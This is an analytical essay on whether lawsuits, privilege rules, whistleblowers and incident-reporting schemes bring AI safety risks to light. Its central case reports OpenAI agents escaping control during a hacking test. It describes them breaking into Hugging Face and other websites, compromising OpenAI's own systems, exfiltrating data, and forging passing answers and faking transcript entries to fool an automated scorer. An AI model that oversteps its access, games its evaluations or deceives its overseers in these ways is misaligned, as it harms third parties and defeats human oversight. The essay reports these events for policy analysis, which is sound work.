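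The judge applied the crime-fraud exception after finding probable cause to believe that Meta had used its lawyers' advice for misconduct, but said she was not deciding whether it had. Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

In January 2026 two California judges examined the same documents and refused to apply the exception. The federal judge had the employees' sworn statements, which Williams had declined to consider. He found no irreversible change to the evidence because Meta still had the versions from before and after the lawyers' advice. A state judge in Los Angeles held that lawyers' advice about which research a client does, how it describes the results and whether it publishes them is privileged unless someone destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation.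 The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* (2026) reports that in July the District's appeals court let Williams's order stand, holding that it was not a "clear and indisputable" error. That standard is hard to meet, so the court didn't necessarily agree with her.

The Los Angeles ruling matters most for OpenAI because California is suing it in state court. If other judges follow that ruling, a developer could keep secret its lawyers' advice to stop studying a danger. The state could still tell a jury that the research stopped, but it would need other evidence to prove why.

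Williams's ruling alarmed the Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta. They argue that companies will seek less legal advice, including advice on how to obey the law, if they can't be sure it will stay private. A state that challenges privilege too often could discourage companies from consulting lawyers, much as the threat of litigation can discourage them from doing research.

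In September 2025, current and former Meta employees gave Congress documents about the company's virtual-reality products. They said that lawyers began screening sensitive research after Frances Haugen leaked internal files in 2021. They also said staff were advised to involve lawyers or write more vaguely, avoiding terms such as "illegal". Jason Sattizahn, a former researcher, testified that the company had made his team delete evidence that adults were sexually propositioning children in virtual reality. Meta called the account a false narrative built from a few examples, and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, in its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022.

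Both accounts could be true. A company could approve 180 studies and block the five most alarming, and a count of approvals doesn't show which studies it rejected or which ones staff never proposed. The whistleblowers also trace the change to a leak and the scandal that followed it, so Meta might have tightened its rules even if no state had sued.

### Did anyone get hurt?

General Motors is the clearest example of a link between cautious writing and physical harm. In 2014 it recalled 2.6 million cars whose ignition switches could slip out of position and disable the airbags, a defect some of its engineers had noticed about a decade earlier. The company's compensation fund attributed 124 deaths to the defect.

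A 2008 presentation told GM staff to avoid words such as "deathtrap", and to write "does not perform to design" instead of "defect". Anton Valukas, a lawyer GM hired to investigate, reported that some employees took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers didn't want them to. This would have made it hard for later investigators to learn what earlier ones knew.

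Valukas, though, mostly blamed engineers for classifying a stalling car as an inconvenience to customers and not realizing that the airbags would fail when the switch moved. Better notes might have helped someone make the connection sooner, but nobody can say how many of the 124 deaths they would have prevented.

Cigarette companies learned that smoking was dangerous and kept selling cigarettes, while their lawyers controlled much of the research. More candid memos would not have made cigarettes safer. Recording a danger protects people only when the company will act on it or someone else can force the company to act.

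### What has changed at AI developers

AI developers have sometimes published less about safety. In spring 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before a full safety report, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one, saying it was not a frontier model. The average score on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on what they disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though the researchers had also changed some of the criteria. Other developers disclosed more, such as Anthropic, whose May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 ran to about 120 pages.

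Former OpenAI employees have also described pressure not to publish. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left in 2024, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on the risks of advanced AI. He blamed the growing influence of the company's communications and lobbying staff, not its litigators. Miles Brundage, a senior policy adviser who left the same year, said publishing constraints were one of his reasons for leaving, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

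Fear of litigation should affect a company's records differently than competition does. A company worried about lawsuits would put less in both its private files and its published reports, mostly on subjects that plaintiffs care about, and its lawyers would be involved. A company worried about competitors would hide its methods but still keep full records for its own engineers. Rushing a release to beat a rival would shorten the testing itself, regardless of what the lawyers thought.

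The Meta documents fit the litigation pattern closely, but most of the evidence about OpenAI doesn't. Florida attributes the shortened testing of GPT-4o in 2024 to a race with Google. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had split up the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) linked the change to streamlining before a stock market listing. OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team. In 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

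OpenAI has also disclosed a good deal while under legal threat. After the fifteen attorneys general sent their preservation demand in August, it acknowledged that its models had also compromised its own research systems, and in November it announced assessments by outside organizations. This suggests that legal threats do not reliably silence developers.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because outsiders normally wouldn't see the legal advice an AI developer receives. They know about the advice to Meta's researchers only because Meta handed over four documents that it then tried to take back. OpenAI's lawyers may have given similar advice, or none.

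### The dismissal of three OpenAI safety employees

Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). OpenAI said its investigation confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

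Korbak, Balesni and Wang replied in a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. The letter says that OpenAI was writing its rules for that work as it went along and that he tried to follow them. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' written reasoning readable, and says he removed sensitive details from what he shared and kept his managers informed. Wang, who had access to an executive's email for recruiting, accidentally opened a sensitive message and says she reported it within minutes. All three denied leaking information about new model designs to the press.

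OpenAI answered the next day that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not say what each person had done, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its corporate interests.

Without the investigation file, outsiders can't tell who is right. A company is entitled to enforce its confidentiality rules, and staff who work with outside evaluators could break them, in good faith or not. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI had already fired two researchers for alleged leaking in 2024. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, later said the supposed leak was a document on safety preparedness that he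 had shared with outside researchers for comment.

California served its subpoena on September 30, a day before the dismissals became public, but OpenAI must have begun its investigation earlier, and neither side has said that litigation played any part. Secrecy explains the dismissals at least as well as litigation does. The effect on records could be the same either way. Korbak and colleagues say that people still at OpenAI are now afraid to speak and no longer know what is allowed. They have an interest in saying so and give no numbers, but they probably know how their former colleagues feel. An engineer who is afraid to send a concern to METR may also be afraid to put it in an email.

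It is unclear whether SB 53 would have protected the three people OpenAI dismissed. It bars large developers from retaliating against safety staff who report serious dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority to act. It doesn't mention outside evaluators such as METR, so a worried employee is safer going to the state, which may help the state's case but delay a fix. The state could ask for OpenAI's file on the dismissals, though the company may claim privilege if its lawyers ran the investigation.

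### Why companies keep testing anyway

The argument that the threat of litigation discourages companies from studying risks assumes that not knowing protects them, but the law tries to limit that protection. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court held asbestos manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert and said they had a duty to test their products. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court treated a company that had deliberately avoided learning a fact as if it knew it. A canceled test can therefore be evidence, especially if a message shows that someone canceled it because they expected a bad result.

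A rough calculation shows how much a developer's decision to test depends on what it would pay for harm from a flaw it never looked for. Suppose a test costs $1 million and has a 20% chance of finding a flaw that would cost $5 million to fix. If left unfixed, the flaw has a 10% chance of causing harm and a lawsuit.

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Test, and fix any flaw | $1 million + 20% × $5 million = $2 million |
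| Don't test, if a court charges $40 million for an unknown flaw | 20% × 10% × $40 million = $0.8 million |
| Don't test, if a court charges $100 million for an unknown flaw | 20% × 10% × $100 million = $2 million |

At $40 million, the developer saves money by not testing, but above $100 million, testing is cheaper. A state that wants developers to test should therefore argue for heavy penalties when a company failed to look for risks, and for lighter ones when it looked and acted on what it found. Punishing companies with detailed files most harshly discourages testing. The example leaves out the cost of lawsuits over harm that happened before the fix, which would make testing less attractive.

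Some laws now require testing. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and regulators have been able to fine violators since August 2026. SB 53 holds large developers to their own published frameworks but lets them choose the tests. A cautious lawyer might respond by making the framework vague, so that the developer is less likely to violate it. SB 53 could therefore lead developers to commit to less in public without changing what they record privately.

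Developers also need evaluations to build and sell their products. The same test shows whether a model can find software flaws for a paying customer and whether it can help a criminal, so lawyers are unlikely to stop it. Commercial need gives less protection to research on harms nobody pays to measure, such as teenagers becoming dependent on a chatbot. Developers will keep studying how long people use their products, but they can more easily drop a study of whether that use makes people unhappy. If litigation chills AI research, it would probably affect studies of such harms first.

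### Protecting candor without hiding the facts

Other industries have tried to protect honest reporting directly. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a federal judge refused to give a plaintiff the minutes of staff meetings about a patient's death, reasoning that doctors would stop speaking freely if courts released such minutes. Lawyers built on the ruling to argue for a "self-critical analysis" privilege covering companies' reviews of their own mistakes, mostly without success. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court ordered a shipping company to give an injured seaman the minutes of its safety committee. The court reasoned that companies have plenty of reasons to hold routine safety reviews, including avoiding lawsuits, and that few would stop because a court might see the minutes.

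Some states passed privilege or immunity laws for companies that audit their own compliance with environmental rules. A 1998 evaluation for the National Conference of State Legislatures found that plants in those states audited themselves about as often as plants elsewhere. This is some of the best evidence against the argument that the threat of litigation discourages companies from studying risks, though it covers routine compliance checks and not research into new dangers.

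In aviation, federal law bars anyone from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in a suit for damages, so the Board can learn from an accident and state its probable cause without deciding who pays. However, its investigators' factual reports are admissible, and a plaintiff can hire an expert who reaches the same conclusion as the Board. A state seeking penalties could also argue that the bar does not apply because its suit is not for damages.

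To learn about near misses, aviation regulators had to ease pilots' fear of punishment. In December 1974, a TWA jet hit a mountain near Washington, D.C., killing all 92 people aboard, after the crew misread an approach chart. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had almost made the same mistake, but their warning reached only United's pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting program in 1975, but pilots were wary of reporting to the agency that could punish them, so NASA took over the program in 1976. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA generally waives penalties for accidental violations that pilots report within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes. NASA has received more than two million reports.

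The count shows that people use the system, but not how much of this information they would have reported without it. Some pilots surely file mainly to avoid a penalty. Even so, NASA's safety alerts depend on reports that an airline or a regulator might never have seen.

The closest thing to a measurement of this effect comes from medicine. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets hospitals send analyses of errors to specialized organizations and makes those analyses privileged. Patients who sue can still get the original medical records. The federal health department's inspector general found that about 59% of the hospitals it studied were working with such an organization by 2019, and nearly all of those found it valuable.

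Reporting is still poor. The inspector general found that hospital staff had reported only 14% of the harm to Medicare patients in a 2008 sample, before the protections were fully in place. In a 2018 sample, hospitals had captured about half. The second study counted more ways of capturing an event, so the law can't account for the whole difference. In both studies, staff often missed events because they didn't recognize them as harm or as something they had to report, and a privilege doesn't fix that. An AI developer has the same problem if its staff see models passing messages on an improvised board and don't realize what they are looking at.

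| Scheme | What it hides | What a plaintiff or state can still get | Evidence that it improves reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-critical analysis privilege | Candid reviews of past mistakes, where a court accepts it | Underlying facts, and usually the reviews too | Little, since courts rarely apply it |
| State environmental audit laws | Audit reports, or penalties for what they reveal | Monitoring data and legally required records | Plants audited about as often without them |
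| Crash-investigation rule | The Board's report and its probable cause, in damages suits | Investigators' factual reports, wreckage, expert testimony | Not measured |
| Confidential aviation reporting | The reporter's name | Flight data, airline records, witnesses | Over two million reports |
| Patient-safety law | Analyses prepared for a safety organization | Medical records, witnesses, records kept for other purposes | Wide use, but hospitals still miss about half of harm |

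Courts have kept some of these protections narrow. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), Florida's Supreme Court held that a hospital couldn't use the federal patient-safety privilege to withhold incident records that state law already required it to keep. An AI law that both required incident reports and protected them would have to say which rule takes precedence. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests but doesn't stop the state from using them in a lawsuit, so it does little to reassure a company worried about being sued.

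### What a scheme for AI might look like

Suppose an AI developer's model reaches the internet during a test and does no damage, and an engineer reports it within ten days to a neutral body like the one NASA runs for aviation safety reports. A sensible scheme would keep the report out of court but leave the network logs, the transcript and the engineer's testimony available as evidence. The state could still prove that the test environment was not isolated from the internet, but it would lose a dated document showing that someone at the company understood this. That loss matters most for penalties that depend on knowledge.

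The protection should end if the developer keeps telling the public that its "tests run in isolated, monitored environments". Otherwise a company could file a report, leave the false claim on its website, and use the filing to hide when it learned the truth.

AI incident reports would be harder to anonymize than aviation reports. Thousands of flights take off every hour, but only a few developers run tests with hundreds of agents, so anyone who read an anonymous account of a swarm that attacked a software platform in July would know which developer was responsible. The neutral body could publish delayed summaries that combine several developers' incidents, but other developers would learn less from them about how to prevent a similar incident.

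The engineer and the company also need different protection. Unlike a pilot, who mainly fears losing a license for reporting a mistake, an AI engineer mostly reports the company's mistakes and may fear the company more than the state. The state would lose no evidence by protecting the engineer from dismissal for reporting to an approved evaluator, and might gain some. Barring the state from using a company's own report against it always deprives the state of some evidence, so the company should have to give something in return, such as a full set of logs that the neutral body keeps and the developer cannot delete.

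## Measuring what a case adds to what was already public

California's complaint against OpenAI describes escaped agents, missed warnings and an attack on Hugging Face. Most of this had been public for months when the state sued. Any measure of what a case exposed has to exclude what was already public.

### How to count

An evaluator can start by listing facts about the risk and recording when anyone could first read each one and who made it public. The evaluator can then credit the state only with the facts that became public because it used its legal powers.

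Each fact has to be narrow enough to have one date. "OpenAI told California it had lost control of its agents over 80 times" meets that test, but "OpenAI's agents escaped" could cover a dozen disclosures. The date should be when the public found out, which may be much later than when the state did. The blacked-out passages in Kentucky's complaint against Character Technologies therefore don't count until a court releases them.

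Complaints often repeat other people's work, so each fact needs to be traced to its source. Florida's June complaint against OpenAI cites a study by the BBC and NPR, which found that chatbots got about 45% of questions about world events wrong or misrepresented the news. It also cites a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. Both came from journalists. The complaint told the public very little that was new, though Florida may still win its case.

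The same rule applies to Minnesota's case against the tobacco companies. The state gets full credit for Rodgman's 1955 report on lung cancer, which R.J. Reynolds had kept secret for 43 years, but none for the 1972 memo about "creating doubt", which Rose Cipollone's lawyers had found years earlier.

A company may also publish something because it expects a subpoena, and outsiders can rarely tell when this has happened. It is best to mark such facts "perhaps" and give two totals, one with them and one without.

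### OpenAI's incidents in 2026

| Date | What became public | Who made it public | Did a state's action bring it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 16 | An AI agent system had broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face | No |
| July 21 | The agents ran on OpenAI's models, during a test of hacking ability | OpenAI | No |
| July 28 | The agents had also used exposed logins to enter four accounts on other services | OpenAI | No |
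| August 5 | Agents had compromised OpenAI's own systems, after earlier incidents in training | OpenAI, at the security conference Black Hat | No |
| August 26 | OpenAI had missed warning signs for weeks | OpenAI | No |
| August 26 | About 1,200 agents had shared a message board and about 700 had joined the attack | METR and Redwood Research | No |
| September 4 | Agents had written about 17,000 posts on a German wiki | Nightingale Collective, a research group | No |
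| September 9 | Agents had reached at least 12 more websites | Outside researchers | No |
| Late September | Agents had gained unauthorized access to government websites in Australia and the US | News reports | No |
| September 25 | Agents had sent training and test data out through other companies' services | OpenAI | Perhaps |
| September 30 | OpenAI had notified 100 outside parties | OpenAI | Perhaps |
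| November 16 | OpenAI had lost control of its agents over 80 times | California | Yes |
| November 16 | Those affected included a law enforcement agency and schools | California | Probably |

California gets credit for one of the thirteen facts, and probably for the last one too. Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026) lists the kinds of victim in the complaint, but OpenAI had already published anonymized summaries of what its agents did, some of which may describe the same organizations. The total for all the states is between one and four, counting the two "perhaps" rows. It could grow, since California's suit is less than three weeks old.

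The letter that fifteen attorneys general sent to OpenAI on August 3 may not have prompted the disclosures later that month. OpenAI (2026) had already mentioned its coming technical report on July 29. The Black Hat talk came two days after the letter, and speakers normally prepare such talks over weeks.

OpenAI was the first to publish six of the thirteen facts, though it may not deserve full credit for all of them. It identified its models as the attackers only after Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) had described more than 17,000 recorded actions by an unknown AI system. A day after the Nightingale Collective disclosed the wiki episode, OpenAI admitted that it had not done so itself, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*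 that the company had kept quiet about the episode for weeks.

The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, and the researchers reconstructed its deleted pages from the edit history without needing a subpoena. But researchers who work this way can find only the traces that agents leave in public, and can't know how many they have missed. Only OpenAI could supply a total, and it gave one to California. News reports put the number of events in OpenAI's public log at 27 or 28, about a third of that total. The public now knows roughly how incomplete the log is, but not what the other fifty or so events were.

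The count treats all facts alike, which undervalues METR's review. OpenAI first said that its models had broken into Hugging Face to get solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Many had impossible tasks and had already worked out how to forge a passing answer, but they thought the scorer would read their transcripts and reject it. A new explanation like this can matter more than the name of another website.

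OpenAI's July statement said its own security team discovered the anomalous activity, but according to the California Attorney General's Office, OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Both accounts could be true if the team noticed the activity without realizing where it led. A dated alert log would settle the question, so a state that published one would earn a row in the table even though both accounts are already public.

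### Why 80 losses of control and 100 notices don't match

The September 30 statement gives the number of organizations that OpenAI warned, while California's figure is the number of times OpenAI lost control of its agents.

OpenAI sends a notice when its models bypassed someone's security controls, may have disrupted an online service, or otherwise harmed a website (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). It also sends one when it can't tell whether the information its agents saw was meant to be public, so a notice doesn't prove that anyone was hacked (TechSpot, *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings*, 2026). Four Australian government bodies received notices (Zahn, *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*). The only confirmed unauthorized access there was to a Medicare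 statistics portal, which an agent entered in June while researching spending on medicines.

A serious loss of control can also produce no notice. When agents took over part of OpenAI's own research systems, there was no outsider to warn. The wiki episode involved about 17,000 posts on one site, so it would produce one notice. Whether it was also a loss of control depends on OpenAI's definition. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that the company calls such posts "agent spam" and puts them outside traditional security categories.

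An invented example shows how both totals could be right:

| Type of event | Losses of control | Notices |
|---|---|---|
| Agents escape but stay inside OpenAI's network | 20 | 0 |
| Agents affect one outside organization | 50 | 50 |
| Agents affect three outside organizations each | 10 | 30 |
| OpenAI isn't sure that anything went wrong | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 100 |

The totals also cover different periods. The notice total counts those sent by September 26, while OpenAI gave California its figure sometime before the November complaint. Both totals were incomplete. According to TechSpot, OpenAI's review covered about 50 petabytes of records and used roughly 7,000 processors at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, with AI systems picking out possible cases for people to examine. The company expected to notify more organizations.

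California could clear this up with one request for a list of every loss of control and the organizations OpenAI notified about each. The first events to examine would be those with no notice, since they either stayed inside OpenAI or affected someone it hadn't told.

### How other channels compare

| Channel | Speed | Depth | Independence | Public reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State investigation and lawsuit | 47 days for California's figure, often years for files | Anything relevant, if a judge enforces the request | High, though an elected official picks the target | Whatever the state puts in a complaint or exhibit |
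| SB 53 incident report | 15 days | A short description | None, since the developer writes it | Yearly summaries without names, from 2027 |
| Outside evaluators at the company | Five weeks for METR's review | Raw transcripts, within an agreed scope | Partial, since the developer grants access and can redact | A published report |
| Whistleblower | Unpredictable | Whatever one person saw or copied | High, though the person may have a grievance | Wide, if the press takes it up |
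| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Often years | High, and across several companies | High, though the president appoints the commissioners | Little until the agency reports or sues |
| Private lawsuit | Often years | Whatever helps one side | Depends on who is suing | Wide after open testimony, often none after a settlement |

SB 53 requires the fastest report. A developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to tell California's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The 15-day report needs only the incident's date, the reason it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. These reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, so journalists have no right to them.

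The public therefore can't tell whether OpenAI filed a report about Hugging Face, or whether it had to. Nobody was hurt, so the break-in would probably require a report only under the law's rule on models that deceive their developer outside a test designed to provoke deception. Some agents faked entries in their transcripts, and the test was designed to provoke hacking, not deception, so the rule could apply. But METR's reviewers found that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not people. A lawyer could argue either side, and the secrecy prevents outsiders from seeing how OpenAI and the state interpret the law.

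From January 1, 2027, the emergency office must publish a yearly summary of the incidents, without names. The summary could still give the legislature good evidence that the law's definition is too narrow, for example if the first one described three incidents across the whole industry when OpenAI alone had admitted to more than 80 losses of control.

Outside evaluators can go much deeper. Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent six days in total at OpenAI and received over a thousand unredacted transcripts. They published 36 days after OpenAI's first statement and took no payment. Their terms let them describe the scope of the work but let OpenAI redact any other nonpublic information. Their main protection was a statement on whether the redactions mattered, like the one in METR's Frontier Risk Report, because a company can insist on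 a redaction but can't make the reviewers say it didn't matter.

The agreed scope limits the review more than the redactions do. The review focused on one week in July and left out the earlier incidents in training, the compromise of OpenAI's own systems and the company's handling of its investigation. Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman on September 9 that he was troubled by reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing. Later arrangements may be more restrictive in one respect, because Transluce's terms bar it from publishing any results about internal-only research models, and such a model was the main driver of the Hugging Face attack.

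None of the thirteen facts came from a whistleblower. Not For Private Gain quotes an OpenAI employee saying that "related incidents have been happening for a while", which hinted at a larger number but didn't give one. Insiders can expose far more, as Merrell Williams did when he leaked 4,000 pages of tobacco files. But nobody can plan when a leak will happen, and the leaker may lose their job, a risk the Nightingale Collective's researchers did not take.

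The Federal Trade Commission can order every large developer to answer the same questions, which no state has yet done. Duball notes reports at the end of September that the agency's inquiry into OpenAI and other developers was likely to escalate. But the agency is slow, and federal law restricts what it can publish. In December 2020 it ordered nine social media and video companies to describe how they used people's data. Its staff reported in September 2024, and mostly described the companies' practices without saying which company did what.

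### What came out in *Musk v. Altman*

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued the company and Altman, claiming that they had abandoned its charitable mission. At the trial, Zico Kolter testified that the Safety and Security Committee had made two formal requests to delay models. He said the committee had also asked for information or more data before its final review on many other occasions, which delayed releases too. Kolter reported no pushback from the company.

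Kolter's testimony was new and useful because outsiders had no other evidence that the committee had ever used its power. It also shows the limits of relying on someone else's lawsuit, since the reasons for the delays are still not public. The parties were arguing about whether OpenAI had kept its promises as a nonprofit, and the testimony probably suited OpenAI, which could cite it as proof that the nonprofit still had real authority. A company is unlikely to resist that kind of disclosure. Musk owns a rival developer, xAI, so his motives for suing weren't purely about safety, but that doesn't make Kolter's sworn answers less reliable.

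The restructuring agreement already entitled California's attorney general to regular meetings with a committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board. The attorney general may have known about the delays, but the public learned of them from a private suit.

### Whether lawsuits are a good way to learn about risks

Wendy Wagner, a law professor, argues in *When All Else Fails* (2007) that litigation is a backup that can force out information when regulation has failed to. Manufacturers know more about their products' dangers than regulators do, and can make that knowledge expensive to obtain. An agency usually sees what companies choose or are required to submit. It has limited staff, and companies lobby or sue when it pushes hard. Plaintiffs' lawyers can compel companies to produce internal files, and they have a strong reason to search thoroughly because they are paid out of what they win.

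California's experience supports part of this. SB 53's reporting system began in January 2026, but the figure of 80 became public through a consumer-protection investigation. The part about lawyers' incentives fits less well, because an escaped agent may leave only a few organizations with a week of cleanup. Most of the work then falls to attorneys general, who have other priorities.

The first objection is delay. California got its figure quickly, but a single number is easier to obtain than files. The states suing Meta waited 32 months for the release of a 2019 study.

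Coverage is also uneven, because lawsuits follow past harm and target famous defendants. The public has a figure for OpenAI but no comparable one for its competitors. METR's Frontier Risk Report had broader coverage, documenting dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

Hindsight is a subtler problem. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski gave two groups the same evidence about the risk of a flood. They asked the first group whether a city should pay for a precaution. They told the second group that the city had gone without the precaution and a flood had followed, and asked whether the city had been negligent. About 24% of the first group wanted the precaution, but 57% of the second group found the city negligent.

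It is easy to make the same mistake about OpenAI's missed warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several that the company failed to act on, and each looks obvious to anyone who knows what came next. To judge the responders who decided on June 27 that the test could continue, a court would need to see the other alerts they handled that month. Their decision would be understandable if 300 similar alerts had turned out to be harmless, but it would look reckless if only three had. A state that wants a fair account, or one that will survive cross-examination, should ask for the false alarms too.

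### How one disclosure leads to the next

Hugging Face's announcement led OpenAI to identify its own models. The attorneys general drew on OpenAI's blog post for their preservation demand, and Alabama drew on that letter for its subpoena. In September, the researchers' findings about the wiki and other websites prompted Blumenthal's letter. California opened its investigation the same month, and its complaint gives the same agent counts as METR, according to Headwaters Wire.

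Each of these steps made it easier for the next investigator to ask precise questions. California's figure will probably help in the same way, since any state or private plaintiff can now ask OpenAI to describe each of the 80 events. METR has urged companies to log such incidents systematically, and a state could demand those logs too.

Agreement between the channels can be misleading because they copy from one another. A reader might find the figure of 700 agents in METR's review, the state's complaint and a dozen newspapers, but these all depend on transcripts that OpenAI supplied, so they don't confirm it independently. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts the figure with an earlier belief that one or two agents were responsible, so the number changed a great deal once outsiders saw the records. It could change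 again if a state obtained records that the reviewers didn't have.

Mistakes spread the same way. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July. OpenAI had said on July 28 that the model was an internal prototype it never meant to release. If that error appeared in a complaint, OpenAI's lawyers would use it to cast doubt on the accurate allegations.
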